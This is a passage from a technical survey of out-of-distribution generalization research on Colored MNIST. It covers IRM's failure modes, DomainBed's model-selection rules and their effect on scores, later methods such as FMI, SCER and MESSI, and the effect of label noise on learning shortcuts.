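A network can now treat green images as coming from the first environment and all others as coming from the second, and predict the more common label in each. At $\rho=0.9$, this rule is correct on 88% of training images but only 35% of test images, while predicting from shape is correct on 75% of training images. IRM's measured accuracy was 58.0% at $\rho=0.8$ and 49.3% at $\rho=0.9$, while a grayscale model stayed above 73%. Guo and colleagues also built intermediate datasets between the original and their version, and IRM's accuracy fell gradually from the original to the new version.

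Their remedy adds to IRM a penalty, taken from conditional domain adaptation, on representations that encode the environment. The better of two versions reached 70.2% at $\rho=0.8$ and 63.9% at $\rho=0.85$. At $\rho=0.9$ it scored 49.3%, no better than IRM alone.

The principle is sound, but the dataset is not a clean test of it. If a quarter of the labels flip at random regardless of shape, at most 75% of an environment's images can have label 1. Reaching 90% requires selecting images by their final label, which changes the relationship between shape and label. A digit from 0 to 4 would then have label 1 about 96% of the time in the first environment and 25% of the time in the second. Under IRM, this difference would count against using shape as well. It does not under the added penalty, because that penalty compares images with the same label.

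Guo and colleagues tried balancing the classes within each environment, but it didn't help. Balancing would make shape an invariant feature again, but it would also make red one. Red is common among images with label 0 and rare among images with label 1, at the same rates in both training environments. With balanced classes and $\rho=0.9$, predicting 0 for red and 1 for anything else is right 92.5% of the time in each training environment. Only the test environment reverses the link between red and label 0, so comparing the training environments cannot reveal that the link is spurious.

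### When shape contains everything about the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the invariant features of the original task partially informative, because color adds information about the label. Invariant features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The researchers expect invariant features to be fully informative in most datasets that people label by hand, with exceptions such as blurred images, where the labeler may have relied on the background.

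The second kind of task needs a different version of Colored MNIST. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* introduced one in which color depends on the digit rather than the noisy label. IRM did no better than ERM on it. Ahuja and colleagues turned it into a ten-class task without label noise, in which each digit has its own color. In one training environment, every image has its digit's color. In the other, 10% of images get a random color. At test time, every image gets a random color.

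Invariance helps little here. When a shape bit always equals the label and a color bit usually does, any linear classifier that gives shape more weight than color makes no errors in any training environment. No classifier can make fewer, so all of these satisfy the IRM constraint when the loss counts errors, however many environments there are. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the remaining dependence on spurious features is harmless if the test data contain only combinations of features that also occur in training. ERM and IRM can both fail if the spurious features take new values at test time, and no method can guarantee success on these classification tasks if the invariant features go beyond their training range.

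Their remedy is the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and discard as much else as possible. In the small example, shape alone takes one bit to store, and shape with color takes more. If both allow perfect prediction, shape alone is the better representation under this principle. They apply it by adding the variance of the representation, as a stand-in for its information content, to the training objective, with or without the IRMv1 penalty.

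The bottleneck can also discard the wrong feature. When labels are noisy and color is the better clue, color is both simple and predictive, and only the invariance penalty counts against it. The two datasets therefore test opposite predictions:

| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with bottleneck | Trained without color correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
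| Ten digits, clean labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 99.0 |

The results match the prediction. On the original task, the IRMv1 penalty produces the improvement, and the bottleneck alone only raises ERM to chance accuracy. On the clean task, the penalty adds almost nothing and the bottleneck adds about eleven points. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two when the kind of task is unknown. Still, the 71.8% accuracy on the clean task is 27 points below that of the model trained without the color correlation, so most of the problem remains.

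The theory also doesn't fully explain why ERM fails on the clean task. About 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a color that doesn't match their digit, or roughly 20 for each mismatched pair of digit and color. Every combination in the test set therefore occurs in training, and a learner that fit unlimited training data without error would classify the test images correctly. ERM seems to have difficulty learning from so few counterexamples.

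The same paper also shows that, in the two-bit example, gradient descent on the ERM objective eventually removes the weight on color, but very slowly. In one calculation, when the bottleneck had reduced the ratio of color's weight to shape's to 0.001, the ratio under ERM was still at least 0.09. Better optimization can fix this kind of failure, but it would not help in Kamath and colleagues' example, where the optimum itself depends on color.

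### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study what happens when there are many spurious features instead of one. Their model assumes unlimited data and two groups of features, both Gaussian given the label. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, while the means of the spurious features change between environments.

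Their main theorem for linear models shows that if the spurious features have $d$ dimensions, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d$ training environments, apart from degenerate cases, but not when there are $d$ or fewer. Each environment imposes one condition on how the spurious features may be combined, and a combination with $d$ adjustable weights can meet up to $d$ conditions. With $d$ or fewer environments, some combination of spurious features therefore has the same best classifier in all of them. A predictor that adds this combination to the invariant features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it.

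A dataset of photographs with 100 independent spurious properties would need 101 environments. This is fewer than in the original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, where the number depends on all the inputs, but still far more than most datasets have.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features near the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. Almost all training examples fall in the region where it looks invariant, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every example, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, its accuracy can be close to zero. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar penalties. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but they don't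 show that training a network would lead to it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that hardly overlap.

Colored MNIST avoids both difficulties. It has one spurious feature and two training environments, which is just enough for the linear theorem, although that theorem assumes Gaussian features and color here is binary. Training also includes every digit in both red and green, so the test set contains no images far from the training data, where a network could switch to a different rule.

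The usual response to these failures is to call for more diverse training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if those environments covered the whole range of possible ones, ERM or training for the worst environment would do as well as IRM, making IRM unnecessary. This argument is too strong for Colored MNIST, where the training color-flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 are far from the test value of 0.9, and IRMv1 mostly succeeds while ERM fails. Two similar environments are enough there because changing the color-flip probability moves the distribution along a single straight line. This is not true of a dataset with many spurious features that change independently.

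## Which validation data decide the score, 2020–2026

A method can fail because of how researchers choose its settings, as well as because of its training objective or environments. IRMv1 and related methods need a penalty weight, a learning rate, a warm-up length and a stopping point. Researchers usually train many networks and keep the one that is most accurate on validation data, which are labeled images held out of training. On Colored MNIST, this procedure discards the right network unless the validation images resemble the test images.

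### Why held-out accuracy favors color

Suppose a search produces one network that classifies by shape and another that classifies by color. By the accuracies worked out earlier, the color network scores higher on held-out images from the pooled training environments (85% against 75%), and also when a whole training environment is held out (80% or 90% against 75%). More validation images from these environments would only make it more certain that the color network is selected, which is the wrong choice.

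Real networks fall between these extremes, but selection still favors those that use color, because any use of color raises held-out accuracy. A search over IRM's settings normally includes some penalty weights too small to matter. With those weights, IRM is effectively ERM, and the search selects one of these settings.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) objects to treating the choice of a method's settings as a detail of experimental design. They call this choice "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model", since it also depends on an assumption about how test data relate to training data. They consider a method incomplete until its authors say how to choose its settings.

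Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing domain generalization methods on equal terms. These methods learn from several environments to predict well in an unseen one. The extended version of their paper, published under the same title (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), covers fourteen methods and seven image datasets.

DomainBed's Colored MNIST keeps the label noise and the color-flip probabilities ($p_e$) of the 2019 task. It divides all 70,000 MNIST images among three environments with $p_e$ of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, keeps the full 28 by 28 pixels, and uses a small convolutional network. The paper's description of the dataset gives 0.3 for the second environment, but the labels in its result tables correspond to 0.2. DomainBed tests on each environment in turn and trains on the other two.

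For each method and test environment, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices and reported means and standard errors. They split each environment 80 to 20, used the larger part for training or for the final test score, and used the smaller part to choose settings by one of three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts of the training environments, pooled together. This assumes that test data will be similar to training data.
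- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training environments, measures its accuracy there, and repeats this for each training environment. The settings with the best average accuracy then go into a final model trained on all of them. This assumes that training and test environments are draws from one distribution of environments.
- **Test-domain validation**, which the paper calls the oracle, keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the smaller part of the test environment. Each of the 20 models gets a single score, at the end of training.

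### Only one of the three cases is hard

DomainBed tests on each of its three environments in turn and trains on the other two, which creates three different problems. Color predicts the label better than digit shape does only if the average $p_e$ in training is below 0.25 or above 0.75.

| Test $p_e$ | Training $p_e$ | Average in training | Color's weight in the best pooled predictor (shape's is 1.10) | Expected test accuracy |
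|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 10% |

Including the reversed environment in the training data cancels most or all of the correlation between color and label, so an ideal ERM learner follows shape without help. Arjovsky and colleagues posed only the problem in which the reversed environment ($p_e=0.9$) is the test environment.

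These are Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 scores for ERM and IRM:

| Selection rule | Method | Test $p_e=0.1$ (%) | Test $p_e=0.2$ (%) | Test $p_e=0.9$ (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
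| Test-domain | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| Test-domain | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

Papers often quote only the average in the last column, which hides most of what the task is meant to measure. An average of 51.5%, which looks like guessing, comes from two nearly solved cases and one in which the model is wrong nine times out of ten. Under test-domain validation, IRM doubles ERM's accuracy in the reversed case, a gain of 30 points, but raises the average by only 10 points.

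The average can also rank the wrong method first. Under training-domain validation, adaptive risk minimization (ARM) has the highest average of the fourteen methods, 56.2%. ARM uses a second network to summarize the environment from its unlabeled images and passes the summary to the classifier. When the training environments include both directions of the color correlation, this summary can help the classifier use color in the right direction, and ARM scores 82.0% when tested at $p_e=0.1$, more than shape alone allows. In the reversed case, it scores 10.2%, about the same as the other methods.

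DomainBed's best-known finding is that no method beats ERM by more than one point when averaged over all seven datasets. The reversed case makes up one twenty-first of that average, so IRM's 30-point lead over ERM there adds only 1.4 points. IRM's overall average under test-domain validation is lower than ERM's, 66.9% against 68.7%, mainly because it does much worse on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, drawings and other images. The finding is a good reason to be cautious about how useful these methods are in general, but it is weak evidence about whether they can ignore a reversed color.

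### What each rule selected

Under training-domain validation, all fourteen methods score between 9.8% and 10.5% in the reversed case. These scores are close to the color rule's 10%, as expected from the arithmetic, and do not show that IRM's penalty failed. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the draws are below 100, the smallest final weight in the search by Kamath and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most methods behave like ERM under some settings. Selecting models by held-out training accuracy favors those settings.

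With only two training environments, leave-one-domain-out validation trains each model on one and tests it on the other. This tests generalization to an unseen environment, but it removes the comparison between training environments that IRMv1 and V-REx rely on. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for a color rule calibrated on the single training environment, and the V-REx penalty is always zero because it is the variance of a single risk.

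In the two easy cases, the rule favors worse models. If the test environment is $p_e=0.1$, the training environments are 0.2 and 0.9. A model trained only on 0.2 relies on color and scores 10% on 0.9. A model trained only on 0.9 relies on the reversed correlation and scores 20% on 0.2. Settings that train well therefore average 15%, while a network that has learned nothing averages 50%, so the rule selects the untrained network. This probably explains why ERM scores 50.0% and 50.1% on cases it can otherwise solve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count the choice of checkpoint as part of selection and rule out early stopping only for test-domain validation, so an almost untrained network could have been among the candidates.

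IRM's 23.1% in the reversed case does not show partial success either. Its standard error is 10.7 points, and two repetitions near 10% with a third near 50%, which is chance accuracy, would give roughly these figures.

Random guessing makes scores under test-domain validation hard to interpret too. In the reversed case, a network that guesses scores 50% and a well-trained ERM network scores 10%, so any method that can be made to guess will appear to beat ERM. MMD, which matches the distribution of features between environments, scores 50.6% with a standard error of 0.2 points, which looks very much like chance. Only IRM, at 58.5% (standard error 3.3 points), and V-REx, at 55.2% (4.0 points), are clearly above chance on average.

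ERM's improvement from 10.0% to 28.7% may come from overfitting. Suppose a network has memorized its noisy training labels so thoroughly that it gives each new image the label of a random training image with the same shape and color. It would follow color on only 65% of the images where shape and color suggest different labels, and would score about 33% on the reversed environment. Selecting on the test environment would favor this network over one that had learned the training distribution properly.

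DomainBed's conditions also disadvantage IRM. Its random batch sizes run from 8 to 512 images per environment, whereas the original experiment used 25,000, and small batches make the IRMv1 penalty very noisy. Training a useful network requires a suitable penalty weight, warm-up and batch size together, and 20 draws may contain few such combinations or none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested the 20-draw budget by giving ERM 100 draws on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and no average changed by more than 1.4 points. But ERM has fewer settings to get right, so this test is not very informative about IRM. In the 2020 version of the study, IRM scored 65.2% in the reversed case under the same rule, so differences of a few points between methods should be given little weight.

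### Balancing the labels against ERM's predictions

Later methods aim to do well in the reversed case without using test images for model selection. *Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) trains two networks at once. One is an ordinary ERM network, and the other learns from a subset of each batch, chosen so that half the images the ERM network assigns to each class have label 0 and half have label 1. Within this subset, the ERM network's predictions don't help predict the label, so the second network has to use other information.

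On the two training environments of the 2019 task, this should work for the same reason environment inference does. Shape matches the label equally often whether a color-following ERM network classifies the image correctly or not. A balanced subset contains equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images, together 30% of the data, so color no longer predicts the label and only shape is left to learn.

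Li and Xie ran the method, FMI, in DomainBed with leave-one-domain-out validation. The table compares it with ERM and the two alternatives that did best in the reversed case, IGA and JTT. IGA is Koyama and Yamaguchi's gradient-matching method. JTT ("just train twice") trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong.

| Method | Test $p_e=0.1$ (%) | Test $p_e=0.2$ (%) | Test $p_e=0.9$ (%) | Average (%) |
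|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 37.7 |
| IGA | 45.2 | 50.0 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| JTT | 29.0 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| FMI | 27.0 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 44.1 |

FMI has the best score of all fourteen methods in the reversed case, and it gets there under a rule that selects color. This is possible because the decision against color is part of the method. Whatever settings the search picks, the second network learns from data in which the ERM network's favorite clue has been neutralized. (The average again misleads, since it places JTT below ERM.)

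As in environment inference, the extra knowledge is the assumption that ERM has learned the spurious feature. This assumption fails in the two easy cases, where balancing removes shape instead of color. With $p_e=0.1$ at test, the best remaining clue in the training data is the reversed color, which is right 55% of the time in training and 10% at test. With $p_e=0.2$ at test, color is useless in training, and the second network can only guess. FMI's measured 27.0% and 47.5% fit this explanation fairly well. Li and Xie acknowledge that these cases violate their assumption, but they attribute the poor scores to the images lost in subsampling and believe that more training steps would help. The calculation gives their explanation little support, because a perfectly trained second network would do even worse with $p_e=0.1$ at test.

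Li and Xie also propose checking the assumption before using the method, by testing whether the distribution of labels given the ERM network's prediction differs in another environment. For Colored MNIST, they ran this check on 200 labeled images with $p_e=0.9$, which are test data in the reversed case. They could probably have used the second training environment instead, since a color rule's accuracy falls from 90% with $p_e=0.1$ to 80% with $p_e=0.2$, while a shape rule's accuracy stays the same.

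### Assuming which mechanisms can change

A causal diagram can replace the missing test images. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) assumes a causal diagram that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the new environment. The method uses the diagram and the training data to compute an upper bound on a classifier's error in any environment consistent with both. A second procedure, causal robust optimization, searches for the classifier with the lowest bound. It alternates between finding a consistent environment in which the current classifier does badly and retraining the classifier to limit its worst error over all the environments found so far.

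For Colored MNIST, the diagram would show that the step from label to color can change but the step from digit to label cannot. The lowest achievable worst-case error is then 25%. The shape rule has that error for every $p_e$, and no rule can do better at $p_e=0.5$, where color carries no information. A selection rule based on this bound would choose shape over color without test images.

That choice depends entirely on the diagram. In one of Jalaldoust and colleagues' examples, a classifier that uses only the causes of the label is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Another classifier uses an effect of the label and is wrong only 3% to 5% of the time, because the mechanism behind that effect is stable. If the diagram for Colored MNIST marked the coloring mechanism as stable, the same reasoning would favor a classifier that uses color.

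*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) requires less detailed knowledge. It splits a prediction into an inference about a hidden quantity, which may change between environments, and a prediction of the label from the input and that quantity, which must stay the same. In Colored MNIST, the hidden quantity can be whether the label flipped. The digit and whether the label flipped determine the label in every environment. When shape and color don't match, however, the probability of a flip drops from 65% in the pooled training data to under 4% at test.

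The method works on the output of a frozen pretrained network. An adversary applies linear changes to that output, called representation transplants, which alter the part that concerns the hidden quantity and keep the rest. It looks for changes that fit the training data but raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains against them. The method scored 76% in the reversed case, while ERM, IRM, V-REx and three other methods scored around 10%. Those baseline scores match DomainBed's results when validation uses no test data. IRM's 58.5% under test-domain validation would be a more demanding comparison.

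The 76% is also one point above the expected accuracy of a perfect shape-only classifier. Chance or a slight use of the reversed color could explain a gap that small. The method's guarantee requires that the pretrained network encode both parts of the prediction linearly and that the transplanted data correspond to possible inputs in the unseen environment. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that nobody can test the second condition without inputs from that environment.

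### The case for and against test-like validation data

The objection to test-domain validation is that it selects models using information from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say it is not a valid way to benchmark, and observe that with unrestricted access one could train on the test environment. Their limit of 20 scores prevents that, but it offers less protection on Colored MNIST than on other datasets. Picking one model out of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, which is far too little to learn to read digits but enough to decide whether to rely on color, because that yes-or-no choice requires only one bit.

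Choosing settings with test images helps only if some of those settings produce a better network. ERM had the same access to test images as IRM and reached 28.7%, so the comparison shows that some of IRM's settings produce a network that relies less on color. It doesn't show that a user without test images could find those settings. The comparison also slightly favors methods with a penalty weight, because their 20 networks vary more than ERM's.

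However, some outside knowledge is unavoidable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue this, noting that every method, including ERM, relies on an assumption about test data that nobody can verify in advance. The two training environments of Colored MNIST are consistent with color staying 85% reliable in the future, in which case the color rule would be better than the shape rule. Choosing shape means expecting, or at least fearing, that color will become less reliable than shape, and no amount of training data can show whether it will.

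One can build such an expectation into a selection rule without using test images. For example, one could keep the most accurate network among those that do equally well in both training environments, assuming that a difference between the two predicts a larger one at test. With DomainBed's roughly 4,700 held-out images per environment, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A network with a true gap of 1.8 points might therefore pass, and by the earlier formulas it would follow color on 18% of images and score about 63% at test. The rule is imprecise, but that score is far better than the 10% from selecting by pooled accuracy.

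How much prior knowledge a method should be given depends on the purpose of the test. DomainBed routinely turns a tenth of the training images gray in its photographic datasets. Turning every Colored MNIST image gray would solve the task without testing the learning method, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out such tricks when the experimenter already knows which features will generalize. Supplying a causal diagram that singles out color is close to the same trick, while assuming that the label's mechanism is stable leaves more for the method to discover. Two methods with equal scores in the reversed case may therefore have solved problems of very different difficulty.

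## Later variants and evidence from natural images, 2020–2026

The name "Colored MNIST" often refers to different tasks in different papers. Scores from these papers may not be comparable, even if the papers choose settings by the same rule, because the tasks differ in their labels, colors, test set or measure of success. Some of the papers also test the same methods on photographs or text, which gives evidence about whether success on colored digits carries over to other data.

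### One name, several tasks

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, use a variant of Colored MNIST to compare optimizers. They keep the two classes but color the background instead of the digit, and the color matches the label on 99% of training images. They describe no label noise. They report accuracy separately for a majority group with the usual colors and a minority group with the opposite ones.

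*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 25% label noise and the reversed test colors. But its main version of the benchmark has one training environment instead of two, and a validation set in which color does not predict the label. The paper scores methods by worst-group accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) rotates the digits as well as coloring them.

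The table compares these versions with the original and with two ten-digit versions described earlier. The last two columns give the expected scores of a rule based only on color and of a rule that identifies every digit correctly by its shape.

| Version | Classes | Label noise | Color matches label in training | Test and metric | Color rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 0–4, 5–9 | 25% | 80% and 90% | Match on 10%; accuracy | 10% | 75% |
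| Kim and colleagues | Ten digits | None described | Strongly, with varying shades | Random colors; accuracy | 10% | 100% |
| Ahuja and colleagues, clean labels | Ten digits | None | 100% and 91% | Random colors; accuracy | 10% | 100% |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | 0–4, 5–9 | None described | 99% | Minority-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Park and colleagues | 0–4, 5–9 | 25% | 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% | Match on 10%; worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% |
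| Nguyen and colleagues | 0–4, 5–9, rotated | 25% | 10% to 100%, depending on environment | Match on 50%, upright digits; accuracy | 50% | 75% |

A score of 50% therefore means different things in different versions of the task. In the original, it is chance accuracy and far above the color rule's accuracy. In the rotated version, it equals the color rule's accuracy, and with ten digits it is five times chance.

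In a paper that uses the name Colored MNIST loosely, scores well above 75% probably mean that the labels were cleaner or the test was easier. For example, if a grayscale model reaches 93% accuracy, no more than about 7% of the test labels can be wrong. On the original task, scores well above 75% would suggest that the model used the reversed color.

The written descriptions can mislead too. Park and colleagues describe their two categories as "zero and four versus five and nine", but they must mean the usual ranges, 0–4 and 5–9, because their version has 60,000 images and MNIST contains only about 27,000 images of the digits 0, 4, 5 and 9.

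### Scoring the worst group

Each combination of label and color is a group, so there are four groups. A rule that predicts the label from color alone classifies every image correctly in two groups and incorrectly in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero no matter how common each group is at test.

This metric also removes a loophole in the original test, where the reversed-color rule scores 90%. That rule's worst-group accuracy is zero, and no rule can be expected to exceed 75% worst-group accuracy. Among images of a single color, shape is the only clue left, and it is wrong for a quarter of the images with each label. A rule's accuracies on the two labels can therefore add up to at most 150%, so at least one is 75% or lower.

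Park and colleagues' result for LfF ("learning from failure") shows why this matters. LfF trains two networks together, a deliberately biased one and a second one that gives more weight to images that are hard for the first. With an 80% color match in training, its average test accuracy was 74.0%, almost what a classifier that identified shapes perfectly would score, but its worst-group accuracy was 4.1%. The two groups in which color disagrees with the label each make up 45% of the test set, so an accuracy of 4.1% on either would have limited the average to at most 57%. The second network must therefore have failed on a group in which color matched the label, as was true of most training images. The extra weight on hard images probably taught it the opposite color rule.

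Park and colleagues give the methods more information than Arjovsky and colleagues did. They provide the group of every training and validation image and choose settings by worst-group accuracy. With these group labels, a method can weight all four groups equally, so that color no longer predicts the label. At the 80% level, simple reweighting reached 73.4%. GroupDRO, which repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, reached 73.1%, and ERM reached 30.9%.

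Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds a penalty to GroupDRO. The penalty compares the network's average internal features across the four groups. It discourages the classifier from using differences between colors within a class and encourages it to use differences between classes within a color. PDE, another method in the comparison, trains first on balanced data and gradually adds the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy as the match between color and class gets stronger, and for a version with one of the four groups missing from training.

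| Method | 80% match | 95% match | 99% match | One group absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| GroupDRO | 73.1 | 70.7 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| PDE | 72.9 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 8.3 |
| SCER | 73.6 | 72.8 | 56.0 | 59.6 |

In the first column, the three methods that use groups are within a point of each other and close to the best possible score, so the task hardly distinguishes them. They differ much more at 99%, where the smallest group has 138 images and about a quarter of those have flipped labels. The 99% setting tests how well a method learns from very few counterexamples that someone has already identified, rather than whether it can discover that color is unreliable.

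Such labels are often unavailable. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, note that they are expensive to collect and may miss subtler biases that a model has learned. Park and colleagues also tested SCER without them on the two training environments of the 2019 task, inferring the groups with the method of Creager and colleagues. The inferred groups matched the true ones for more than 95% of images. SCER then averaged 72.6% at test, compared with 58.5% for IRM with inferred environments, although SCER's standard deviation was 5.5 points.

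### ERM within three points of the oracle

On the original task, ERM scored 17.1% and the grayscale oracle 73.0%. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, report a very different picture:

| Method | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Network trained to suppress color | 74.5% | 91.5% |
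| Grayscale oracle | 82.0% | 93.0% |

The setup explains most of the difference. The oracle's 93% accuracy rules out 25% noise in the test labels. The color-flip probabilities of the two training environments differ by 0.4, so they average at least 0.2. In the original, they differ by only 0.1. If the training labels are about as clean as the test labels, shape predicts the label better than color does on the pooled data, and an ideal ERM learner would rely on shape. The remaining problem is a shortage of data, which is why ERM's gap to the oracle shrinks from 13 points to 3 as the training set grows.

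Zhou and colleagues mainly study how different the environments must be. For a linear model with Gaussian data, they prove that the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments. By that scaling, a gap of 0.1 would require sixteen times as many images as a gap of 0.4. They also construct problems in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant features from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. They don't count Colored MNIST among these problems, because the change in color's correlation with the label is easy to measure.

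Their colored-digit results are weaker evidence for the value of diverse environments. With 2,000 images, raising the gap between the environments' color-flip probabilities from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's accuracy from 83.5% to 94.5%. But it also increased ERM's from 82.0% to 92.0%, even though ERM ignores environment labels. At a gap of 0.8, the average color-flip probability must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so color predicts the label poorly in the pooled data. Most of IRM's improvement therefore seems to come from the weaker shortcut, and only about one point from comparing environments.

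### Adding rotation

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a method can enforce too much invariance. Some useful features may be stable in several environments but not all, and a method that aligns every environment with every other would discard them. To test this, they wanted to add environments one at a time without adding training images.

Each environment in Rotated-Colored MNIST has a rotation angle, in steps of 45 degrees, and a color-flip probability, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 0.9. The label noise and coloring procedure are the same as in the original task. Rotation doesn't predict the label, but it makes the invariant feature harder to recognize. Models are trained on 3 to 17 environments with a fixed total number of images, tuned only on data from those environments, and tested on upright digits with a color-flip probability of 0.5.

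The paper compares its method, MESSI, with CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's features across all environments. MESSI has several subnetworks called experts, and each expert aligns features mainly across the environments whose images the network sends to it.

| Method | Best accuracy at any number of environments | Accuracy with the most environments |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 71.96% | 69.38% |
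| CORAL, strongest penalty | 67.69% | 59.78% |
| MESSI | 75.31% | 73.45% |

CORAL's drop is larger with a stronger penalty, which supports the suspicion about excessive alignment. MESSI's best score is slightly above the 75% ceiling, but chance could easily explain that. At least 18 environments share 70,000 images, so with an even split the test set has fewer than 3,900 images, and the score's standard error is about 0.7 points or more.

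In this version, the color-flip probability averages 0.45 over the whole grid, so as the number of environments grows, the pooled data usually contain little correlation between color and label, much less than in the original. A method could therefore do well on this version by handling rotation and still rely on color in the original task.

### How label noise can favor a shortcut in a finite sample

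In the 2019 task, label noise makes color the better predictor even with unlimited data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, describe a different effect, which depends on memorization. Their model is a linear classifier with many more input features than training examples. A few features are invariant and classify the clean data perfectly, a few are spurious, and thousands are irrelevant but let the classifier memorize individual examples.

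Suppose the spurious feature matches the clean label with probability $\gamma$, and a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ labels then flip at random. A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorize the flipped examples, a fraction $\eta$. One based on the spurious feature has to memorize every example where that feature disagrees with the final label, a fraction $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta$. The difference between the two is

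$$(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

Both classifiers can fit the training data completely. Among such solutions, gradient descent tends toward the one with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the spurious classifier has weights at least as small overall if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C .$$

The left side is the additional weight needed to use the invariant features instead of the spurious one, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorize an example. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, a classifier that relies on the invariant features memorizes ten fewer examples if the labels are clean, but only five fewer if a quarter are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the benefit of learning the invariant features, which are harder to learn.

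In this model, more data helps because the right side grows with $n$. Qiao and Low confirmed this in a simulation with $\gamma=0.99$. With clean labels, ERM classified the minority group almost perfectly. Its errors rose steadily as label noise increased and fell with a larger sample. More data does not help in this way on the original Colored MNIST, because its colors are based on the labels after flipping.

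They then varied the noise on Colored MNIST itself, choosing settings with a small validation set from the test distribution. ERM was competitive when the noise was close to zero. As the noise increased, IRM and V-REx performed much better than ERM and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images. GroupDRO performed slightly worse than IRM and V-REx. When training was extended from 5,000 to 20,000 steps, GroupDRO memorized wrong labels as ERM did, while IRM and V-REx still memorized few of them.

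Qiao and Low explain IRM's resistance to memorization by looking at one image at a time. For an image with label 1 and logit $h$, the IRMv1 penalty is proportional to $h^2(1-s(h))^2$, where $s(h)$ is the predicted probability. The penalty is zero at $h=0$, peaks near $h=1.28$ and then falls. To memorize the image, the network has to move $h$ past this peak, much as it does when the penalty is too strong at the beginning of training. This is only a partial explanation, because the real penalty squares an average over many images, whose contributions can cancel. Qiao and Low also note that a network that has memorized everything satisfies both IRM and V-REx.

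### From digits to photographs and text

Qiao and Low next tested whether this resistance to noise helps on photographs. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. One version of each dataset used the four groups as environments. Another, marked with a plus sign and modeled on Colored MNIST, had two environments with different shares of the minority groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the original labels and after adding 10% label noise.

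| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 → 61.4 | 87.0 → 58.8 | 87.4 → 59.2 |
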